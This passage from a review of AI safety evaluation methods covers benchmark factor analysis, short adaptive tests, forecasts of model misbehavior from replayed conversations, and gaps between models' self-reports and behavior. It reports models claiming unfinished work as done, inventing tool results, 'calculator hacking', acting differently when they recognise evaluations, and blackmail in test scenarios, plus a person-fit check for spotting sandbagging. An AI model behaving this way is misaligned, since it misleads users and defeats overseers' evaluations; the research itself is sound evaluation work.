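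Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted IRT models with several dimensions directly to the items, instead of first reducing each benchmark to one number. To choose the number of dimensions, they compared how probable each IRT model made the complete sets of answers from held-out AI models. On a logarithmic scale, a second dimension improved the fit by 14,718 units, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by only 2,286. The Bayesian information criterion was best with two dimensions. They conclude that at least two dimensions are well supported and that the evidence for a third is weaker.

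The evidence for the factors' names is weaker than the evidence for their number. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusals, but Do-Not-Answer shares a factor with TruthfulQA and AdvBench shares one with a health benchmark. The grouping does match how the benchmarks are scored. Language models judged the responses on all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, and both benchmarks in the contextual harm factor were scored by searching the responses for set phrases. The other two benchmarks used a classifier and a measure of text similarity.

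Each benchmark had only its own scorer, so the study can't separate the scorer's effect from that of the content. Desai and colleagues had already found that a shared scoring format predicts agreement between some safety benchmarks better than a shared concept does. Scoring the same replies with several judges would show whether "contextual harm" is a tendency of the models or a by-product of scoring by phrase search.

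The dimensions also depend on which benchmarks go into the analysis. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) covers 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks. In that mix, it found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. BBQ, the bias test, correlated 0.85 with general reasoning but almost not at all with safety.

Ai2 found the same kind of mixing within single benchmarks. HarmBench's direct and contextual requests followed the safety dimension, but its copyright requests were much less aligned with it and leaned toward reasoning. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts, the harmful ones followed safety, while the 250 harmless ones were more closely associated with reasoning. Each benchmark's total score therefore combines items that rank models differently, and the mix depends on how many prompts of each kind the designers wrote.

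### The trade-off that an average hides

Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off with other benchmarks and models.

An unweighted average of these benchmarks cancels out much of the difference between models. If each benchmark's scores are standardized to a variance of 1, the average of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench has a variance of 0.95. Adding OR-Bench-Hard lowers the variance to 0.21, so very strict and very permissive models can get similar scores.

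The average also favors strictness, because five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and only one is devoted to penalizing unnecessary refusals. If a developer makes a model more cautious, raising its score by 0.10 on each of those five and lowering it by 0.30 on OR-Bench-Hard, the average of the eight benchmark scores rises by 0.025. Averaged over all 5,067 items instead, the score falls by 0.024 because OR-Bench-Hard has the most items, so whether the model counts as safer depends on the weighting.

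Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that all three benchmarks gave higher scores to stricter models. Rankings of held-out models based on 25 adaptively chosen items then had a correlation of 0.96 with the full average of the three, up from 0.79 with the original scoring. In the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the accuracy of 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any of their item-selection methods achieved.

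Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the unreversed average as incoherent. But the reversed average measures readiness to refuse. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart still needs the small differences that remain after readiness to refuse cancels out, and a short test measures those differences badly. They recommend reporting distinct abilities separately wherever benchmarks diverge.

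The two-parameter formula has a related weakness, because it assumes that a higher θ always makes passing more likely. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for tendencies that can be too weak or too strong. Each item has a lower and an upper limit, and a model is likely to pass if its tendency lies between them. In the paper's example, an AI system that likes red objects has to pick the pot that holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to failure. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

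Caution might work the same way. The right response to a question about medication doses might be an answer with a warning, so a refusal and a careless reply would both fail. On a benchmark of such questions, a low score could mean the model was either too cautious or not cautious enough.

### How few items reproduce a total

Many items rank the models alike, so an evaluator can skip most of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three factors and tried the tests on held-out models. The table compares the resulting rankings with those from 25 items drawn at random from the same benchmarks in the same proportions.

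| Factor | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items | Reduction in score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 | 24% |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 | 15% |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 | 3% |

Adaptive tests can be even shorter. The roughly ten items that recovered the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard also estimated the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. Running only those items cuts the cost of those benchmarks by 97% to 99%. With 25 items, the error was 4% to 21% lower than with random items. With 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

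The Spearman–Brown formula may explain why carefully selected items lose their advantage over random ones as a test gets longer. If items correlate 0.2 on average, a test of ten random items has a reliability of 0.71 and a test of 50 has 0.93, so careful selection can add little to the longer test.

Spagliardi and colleagues found that adaptive testing saved more items on some benchmarks and none on others. It beat random selection until about 50 items on AIR-Bench 2024 and until somewhere beyond 260 on Anthropic Red Team. It had no advantage on HarmBench, where 17 adaptive items reproduced the full ranking at 0.90 and 17 random items at 0.92. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an advantage on HarmBench, but they measured errors in the score, used only 296 items and had more than twice as many models.

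The strangest result came from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 items, where adaptively chosen items reproduced the full test's ranking of models less accurately than random items did. The ranking from 3,000 adaptively chosen items correlated only 0.82 with the full ranking, compared with 0.97 for random items. Scoring the random items with IRT also gave 0.97, so the problem was how the items were selected, not how they were scored. One possible explanation is that the most discriminating items measure something narrower than the benchmark as a whole. Another is that Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten models, which left only 19 for estimating how well each item discriminates.

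Discrimination is hard to estimate from so few models. If an item separates the models perfectly, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. To check for this problem, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models in half. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured those items' discrimination again in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

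The researchers then added a statistical assumption that extreme discrimination values are unlikely, which raised the figures to 68% and 76%. The items that look most useful are therefore still somewhat overrated. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also found, in simulations covering 18,000 conditions, that fast estimation methods could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when models were few or unevenly distributed.

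Running the same models more often would not solve this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated runs reduce the noise in a model's answers but don't supply additional models.

Short tests are still useful to a developer who wants to check a model every week during training. They work because the items are redundant, but only for estimating the total score. In the example with 100 items, ten random items would give a fair estimate of the total but would have a 90% chance of leaving out item 1, the best single predictor of the outcome. Selecting items by discrimination is no safer, since it favors items that agree with the rest.

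An item whose results don't match the total score may be badly written or badly scored. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses item statistics to find faulty questions, also lists the possibility that the item measures something different from the others.

Scores on capability tests are redundant too. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores. Five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of about 4 points. They add that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running because it can show where a model fails.

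Ai2 used its two dimensions to predict results on questions a model had not yet answered. The predictions were right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a rule that assumed the model would do as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. Part of this gain must come from accounting for question difficulty, which the simple rule leaves out. The plain average was slightly better than IRT at ranking models on randomly held-out questions.

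### What the pattern of answers adds

IRT also predicts which items a model at a given level should pass. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a model's actual pattern of passes and failures is, given its overall level. Suppose three items have equal discrimination, so every model that passes two of them gets the same θ, and a model at that θ has estimated chances of 95%, 80% and 25% of passing each item. The probability of passing the two easier items and failing the hardest is 0.95 · 0.80 · 0.75 = 57%, while the probability of failing the easiest and passing the other two is 0.05 · 0.80 · 0.25 = 1%.

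The statistic that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, called *l*z, applies this idea to a whole test. It takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the value expected at the model's θ, and divides by the standard deviation:

*l*z = (log-likelihood − expected log-likelihood) / standard deviation

A strongly negative value means the model failed items it was expected to pass, passed items it was expected to fail, or both. In exams for people, this can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

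The researchers tested whether it could also reveal a model that behaves differently because it is being evaluated. They used three wordings to instruct models to be as cautious as possible during a HarmBench test. The instruction covered every item in some runs, and in others only the model's weakest category of harm or only items with a trigger phrase. They call all of this sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance, but here the instruction made the models look safer than they normally are.

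At a threshold that flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models, the check flagged 28 of 31 runs with extra caution in one category and 29 of 30 with extra caution after a trigger phrase. It flagged only 11 of 31 runs with extra caution across the whole test, because a uniformly cautious model looks much like an ordinary model with a higher θ. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of those runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

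These rates come from only about ten runs for each combination of wording and coverage, and every model had been instructed to behave this way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to do so might be harder to catch. False alarms also matter. If 5% of the models an auditor tests were selectively overcautious, and the check caught 90% of them but flagged 10% of the rest, only about a third of the flagged models would be overcautious. A flag still gives an auditor a reason to examine a model more closely, which an average score could not have done.

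Models with the same levels can still differ on many individual items, which is the result most relevant to predicting from single items. The 134 models form 8,911 pairs, and in 41 of these, a 40-item test could not distinguish the two models on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in these 41 pairs got different results on a median of 1,052 items, about 21% of the total. Of the 41 pairs, 24 were versions or sizes from one developer and 17 combined models from different developers.

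Some of that disagreement is noise. When the same model answered the items again, its results changed on a median of 2.8% of the Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of the TruthfulQA items, where the scoring is sensitive to small changes in wording. If the other six benchmarks were as stable as Do-Not-Answer, a model's results would change on about 320 items in all. That would leave roughly 700 of the 1,052 to explain, or fewer if those six benchmarks are noisier.

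The differences are stable enough to identify models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new answers to 500 items from each of 16 models listed by an online service and compared them with the earlier answers. They correctly matched 13 of the 14 distinct models. The method couldn't separate two of the listings. Each one's answers agreed with the other's at least as well as with its own earlier answers, so the two were probably the same model under different names.

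The items therefore measure stable, item-specific differences between models that θ doesn't capture. But some of these differences may be trivial, as when one model refuses a request with a phrase that the scorer recognizes and another refuses in different words. An evaluator would have to compare the differences with later behavior to tell which ones are useful.

Neither study includes data on how the models behaved later. In a post about their work, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their item parameters apply to the models they tested, and that new settings and future models will need their own calibration. In the paper, they warn that short tests don't show that a benchmark predicts safety in deployment. They also say that anyone who bases an important safety claim on these scores, or on the factors they named, first needs evidence that the scores predict what they are supposed to.

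## Which measurements forecast what a model later does

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked forecasts of misbehavior against records of how the company's models behaved in ChatGPT after release.

Their forecasts are also averages, but over a representative sample of what users had recently written rather than prompts chosen to be difficult. The results suggest that which prompts a test contains, and how much each one counts, may matter more than the number of prompts.

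### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, starts from conversations that people had with an earlier model:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
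4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the replies for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026.

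The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already relies on these when it decides whether to release a model. The other uses the previous model's rate of misbehavior as the forecast for the new model.

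### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehavior will become more or less common. Challenging prompts exist for nine of the forbidden-content categories. Across three changes of model, the real rate in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of that size.

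Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so these prompts predicted no change all three times, while the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Part of the simulation's advantage therefore comes from the extremism prompts being too easy to reveal differences between the models.

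Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have completed unfinished work | 281 | 256 | 259 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 127 | 268 | 322 |
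| Hateful content | 25 | 18 | 39 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 16 | 25 | 16 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |

The method's best result is in the second row, where the rate of false statements about tools more than tripled and the simulation forecast it almost exactly. Its worst is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation underestimated its rate 21-fold, and GPT-5.2's rate would have been a much better guess.

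Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories and three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That figure overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehavior are about a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates. Copying GPT-5.2's rates, without running GPT-5.4, would have given 0.87.

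The researchers' preregistered scoring rule led to the same conclusion. The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much, and in those that do, copying the old rate is necessarily wrong by at least a factor of 1.5.

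The simulation was better than rate estimates from the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories and on average (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as a confirmed prediction, because they corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of only 1.5-fold, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. To find the source of the large errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The biggest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools responded. If the simulation had reproduced the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Conversations with the previous model were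 therefore a fairly good substitute for those with the new one.

The design gives the forecasts an advantage because the same grader scores the simulated and real replies, and any quirk in its judgments affects both the forecast and the outcome. The forecasts estimate how often that grader will flag a model's replies, so they are only as useful as the grader is accurate.

### Why the choice of prompts matters

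A model's rate of misbehavior after release is a weighted average over the situations it meets:

rate = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*f*ₙ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of real use that consists of situation *i*, and *f*ᵢ is how often the model misbehaves in it. A benchmark score is the same kind of sum, but its weights depend on how many prompts of each kind the designers wrote.

Suppose two coding agents, D and E, do ordinary jobs and jobs with a tight deadline. D misreports failed tests in 1% of ordinary jobs and 10% of deadline jobs, and E in 3% and 6%. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of job gives D a failure rate of 5.5% and E 4.5%, so E looks safer. If only 5% of real jobs have a tight deadline, D will misreport failed tests in 1.45% of its jobs and E in 3.15%. As with HarmBench's copyright prompts, adding more test jobs in the same proportions would not correct the ranking.

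Deployment simulation is a version of the item rule that gets its weights by sampling real user traffic at random, so an evaluator doesn't have to fit hundreds of weights to the later behavior of a few other models.

The estimates from the challenging prompts depended on earlier models. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a two-parameter line to the results of just three models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

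Another advantage of representative prompts is that models rarely take them for tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to another copy of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The copy identified at least 98.9% of the conventional evaluations in every group, but labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 referred to how it was being overseen in its reasoning in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use. An item can therefore closely match an outcome in content and still predict it badly if the model recognizes the item as a test and behaves differently.

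Random sampling also finds failures that nobody thought to write a test item for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of a simulated release would have found it beforehand. This is one example of a fairly common behavior, so it gives little idea of what else an audit would catch.

The method is weak at measuring severe but rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and still uses adversarial tests for such risks. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then weighting the results to correct for it. If risky conversations make up 1% of real use but half of the sample, each failure in them counts as 0.02 of a failure, and each failure elsewhere counts as 1.98. The evaluator can then study risky conversations closely and still estimate the overall failure rate.

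Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 work sessions of OpenAI employees. They then asked a judge to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. When the imitating model had no extra help, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services.

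Each of these forecasts covers a whole category, so they don't test whether single prompts forecast better than averages. The results do support forecasting each category separately rather than relying on one safety score. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of false statements about tools tripled while help with violent wrongdoing fell by more than a third, so a single score could not have predicted both changes.

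### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors can't see ChatGPT's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared with the users' consent. Five OpenAI models wrote new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, and a grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehavior.

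Misbehavior rates on WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with rates in real use. Most of that correlation probably reflects which kinds of misbehavior are common in general, so comparing models within each category is more informative. Within categories, the models' rankings on WildChat and in real use had an average correlation of 0.57. Williams and colleagues also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

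Forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts based on WildChat. Both samples were very large, so the difference comes mainly from how well the prompts match current use. The WildChat forecasts were least accurate for misbehavior that involves tools or long tasks, which are rare in WildChat's mostly short conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll also tried a single overall score. Fifteen models from four developers answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight. The two rankings correlated at 0.97, although the prompts were very different.

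This is strong evidence for a general factor across developers, but weaker evidence that ordinary conversations can predict dangerous behavior. Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case both scores would measure the same everyday quality. Release dates could also explain part of the agreement, because both scores tended to improve in newer models. Neither ranking uses records of what other developers' models did after release.

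### Weighting benchmark failures by how often requests occur

An evaluator who has only a benchmark can still borrow weights from real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying the failure rate in each category by how common such requests are:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) · prevalence

The paper's example combines the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, on AIR-Bench 2024 with how often each type of request appears in WildChat. The last column below shows the formula's results for the printed figures.

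| Type of request | Refused | Share of real requests | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(The paper itself gives 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, apparently because the two prevalences were swapped in one of its columns.)

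The refusal rates for the four categories differ by at most 17 percentage points, but the expected number of failures differs about 800-fold. An unweighted average of the refusal rates would therefore poorly predict how many harmful replies users will see.

Weighting failure rates by prevalence doesn't change how models rank within one category, because every model's rate is multiplied by the same prevalence. It can change the ranking only when the evaluator adds up several categories.

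It also assumes that a model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's prompts, which may be much harder. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of OpenAI's challenging prompts about harassment, while graders found harassment in only 0.06% of its replies to real users. An evaluator would need to know how common such difficult requests are, not just how common the whole category is.

The formula also leaves out how severe each failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends combining a failure's likelihood with its severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks it reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

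### Specific and general questions about behavior

Asking a model how it would behave takes much less work than simulating its release. Several studies have tested whether the answers predict behavior, and some compare narrow questions with broad ones, as the personality research did with people. But questionnaire items differ from safety-benchmark items because they record what a model writes about itself rather than what it does. These studies can suggest how much a close match between question and behavior improves prediction, but they can't settle whether single safety items predict better than overall safety scores.

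Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five traits with general statements about, for example, being a cautious person. The other asked about attitudes and intentions toward one specific behavior, such as flipping cards carefully in a card game. The models then did four tasks that tested risk-taking in the card game, sycophancy (giving in to social pressure), honesty (how well their stated confidence was calibrated) and implicit bias.

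The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings, such as system prompt and amount of randomness, and correlated its answers with its behavior across those runs. The correlations therefore show whether a model's behavior shifts along with its answers, but not whether models that describe themselves as more honest than others are more honest.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated 0.40 on average with behavior on the three tasks other than implicit bias. The most predictive Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. For comparison, people's intentions correlate about 0.47 with what they do, and their broad traits rarely more than 0.20.

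The advantage shrank when the task took place in a separate conversation. The table shows the correlations for the specific questions.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation overall. The sycophancy results show why. The models answered the questionnaire fairly similarly in both setups (0.59), but how sycophantically they behaved in one was unrelated to how they behaved in the other (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had been influencing the behavior. A model that had just answered questions about a way of acting tended to act that way, so its answers served partly as instructions.

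For implicit bias, by contrast, stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers, and this held across conversations. A stable negative correlation is as useful for forecasting as a positive one of the same size, but only if the evaluator knows its direction beforehand. Kocielnik and colleagues expected a negative correlation here because research on people had found similar reversals.

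Evaluators need measures that predict behavior in a separate conversation, since users don't begin by giving a model a questionnaire. In separate conversations, specific questions kept most of their predictive value for honesty but lost it for sycophancy. A narrow measure can therefore predict better than a broad one when tested in the same conversation as the behavior, yet be useless for predicting how a model behaves with users.

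### Self-reports compared across models

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) used 300 questionnaire items to study how models differ. The items covered habits typical of language models, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, each measured by 10 to 29 items with a reliability of at least 0.93.

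Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Across the models, self-reports correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Of the five traits, verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Self-reports of guardedness, or how cautious a model is, correlated −0.14 with the ratings, even though the human ratings were most reliable for that trait.

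These are averages of many items, so they don't show whether particular items would have done better. Contreras published the answers and ratings, so other researchers could check this, though 25 models is a small sample for choosing among 300 items. Making the questionnaire more reliable could hardly help, because its reliability is already close to the maximum. Its results are consistent but have little to do with how the models behave.

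The form of the question also affected the result. Some items asked directly about a tendency, and others described a situation and offered four possible responses. When both kinds addressed the same tendency, their rankings of the models were uncorrelated (−0.07). An evaluator therefore can't assume that a good predictor will keep working after being rewritten in another format.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched questions and behavior more closely. They turned 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice and can take one of two actions. Three people checked that each scenario tested its statement. Even so, the 25 models' self-descriptions poorly predicted their recommendations. Many models' questionnaire answers favored thinking before acting, but their advice to users often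 favored acting on impulse.

Random variation in the replies can't explain this gap. When a model answered the same scenario 20 times, it recommended the same action more than 90% of the time on average, even in scenarios that divided human raters. So a single scenario can be a fairly reliable measure of what a model does in that situation. But the models also mostly agreed with one another, which leaves few differences between them to predict.

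### From one scenario to another

If self-reports fail, an evaluator can write a scenario like the one of concern and see what the model does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this method and 14 others for predicting behavior. They used nine evaluations, covering problems such as sycophancy, cheating on tasks and blackmail, and 12 model versions built on nine base models. Within each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed the behavior in different situations and checked how well each method predicted which situations had the highest rates. The table shows some of the average correlations.

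| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with measured behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| The model's behavior in newly written scenarios of the same kind | 0.14 |
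| Other models' behavior in the same situations | 0.53 |

The models' answers contained some information about how AI systems behave in general but almost none specific to the model answering. The answers matched the model's own behavior only slightly better than other models' behavior (0.27 versus 0.25). The models also predicted that they would behave better than AI agents in general, with rates of harmful behavior 9 to 15 percentage points lower.

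The result for new scenarios matters most here because it comes from observing what models do. Another model wrote these scenarios from descriptions of the original situations, so their topics matched closely. They still predicted the original results poorly, and showing the scenario writer the exact test items didn't help (0.11). The exception was the evaluation of blackmail and leaking, where new scenarios reached 0.56, higher than any other method. Blandfort and Pawar don't establish why, and one evaluation out of nine is weak evidence for a general rule.

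Details that seem unimportant to a scenario's writer may change how a model responds, so even a well-chosen scenario may not predict one narrow kind of misbehavior. Deployment simulation has less of this problem because it reuses real conversations word for word and averages over a great many of them.

The best predictor used no data from the model whose behavior it predicted. It works because many situations prompt misbehavior in all models alike, but it is little help in choosing between models, since it predicts almost the same thing for each one. Its correlation with actual behavior was 0.89 for cheating on tasks but −0.09 for policy violations by customer-service agents. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 10% of the reliable variation in cheating was specific to individual models, compared with nearly all of it for policy violations. Tests of how agents follow rules are therefore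 more promising than tests of cheating for finding differences between models.

Another approach describes items by what they require of a model, so that a prediction rule can cover new items. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* tested this with 12 models on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams. A language model rated every question on 18 abilities it requires and on three tendencies that could affect the answer, such as risk aversion and a readiness to answer without knowing. For each tested model, the researchers fitted a rule that uses these ratings to predict which questions the model will get right.

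Accuracy here is the chance that the rule ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a benchmark left out of the fitting, adding the tendencies to the abilities raised accuracy by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from benchmarks already used in the fitting, the gain was only 0.0015.

The gain is small, and it was measured in predicting exam answers, not misbehavior. But the rule needs only 21 ratings per question, rather than a separate weight for each of several hundred items. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides rating guides and sets of items for applying this method to more tendencies.

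None of these studies compares single safety items with a composite score as predictors of the same later behavior. Wang and colleagues come closer, because they report how different parts of one benchmark relate to an outside test. R-Judge, the test of labeling agents' records, contains both harmless and unsafe ones. For 18 models, they compared results on R-Judge with how well the models avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, after adjusting for general knowledge:

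| R-Judge score | Correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaking |
|---|---|
| Share of harmless records labeled safe | +0.41 |
| Share of unsafe records labeled unsafe | −0.46 |
| Average of both shares | +0.19 |

Scores on the two halves of the benchmark correlate with later behavior in opposite directions, so averaging them removes most of the relationship. This is probably because models differ in how readily they label anything unsafe, and that difference cancels out in the average, just as differences in readiness to refuse do. Reporting a score for each half would have preserved this information without fitting hundreds of item weights.

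The finding is worth testing further, but Wang and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory, and correlations of this size from 18 models are too imprecise to rely on. They had predicted a relationship with AgentHarm's scores instead, but did not find one.

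## Why a small number of models makes item-level prediction unreliable

Suppose an evaluator gives 877 prompts to 24 models, roughly the size of Petrova and Burden's study, and looks for the prompt that best predicts how often each model misreports failed tests. Even if no prompt has any real connection to that outcome, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.64. The informative item in the 100-item example had a true correlation of only 0.54, so even if one of the 877 prompts were that informative, an evaluator who picked the strongest correlation would usually pick a useless prompt.

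### The largest correlation that chance produces

For an item unrelated to the outcome, the correlation *r* across *n* models varies by chance in a known way. The quantity

*t* = *r* · √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

follows Student's t distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. This is exact if the outcome is normally distributed across models, even when the item is scored 0 or 1, and approximate otherwise. The typical largest correlation among 877 independent items then takes three steps:

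1. Let *p* be the probability that a single unrelated item correlates more strongly than some value *c*, in either direction. The probability that all 877 items stay below *c* is (1 − *p*)^877.
2. The median of the largest correlation is the *c* that makes this probability 0.5, so *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/877) = 0.00079.
3. With 22 degrees of freedom, *t* is larger than 3.89 in size with that probability. Solving for *r* gives 3.89 / √(3.89² + 22) = 0.64.

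If the evaluator counts only correlations in the expected direction, the figure is 0.61.

The usual protection against chance findings is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 877 items, the threshold becomes 0.05/877 = 0.000057, which requires a *t* of 4.97. With 24 models, that means a correlation of 0.73. An item with a true correlation of 0.54 would reach 0.73 in about 8% of samples of that size. It would have a stronger correlation than all 876 other items, if they were unrelated to the outcome, in about a quarter of samples.

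The table repeats the calculation for 81 models (the number in the HarmBench response matrix), 192 models (the number in the largest item-level study of safety benchmarks), and 1,000 models. The last two columns show how often a truly predictive item would pass the correction.

| Models | Typical largest chance correlation | Correlation needed | Item with true correlation 0.54 passes | Item with true correlation 0.20 passes |
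|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 81 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 90% | 1% |
| 192 | 0.24 | 0.29 | over 99% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.13 | over 99% | 99% |

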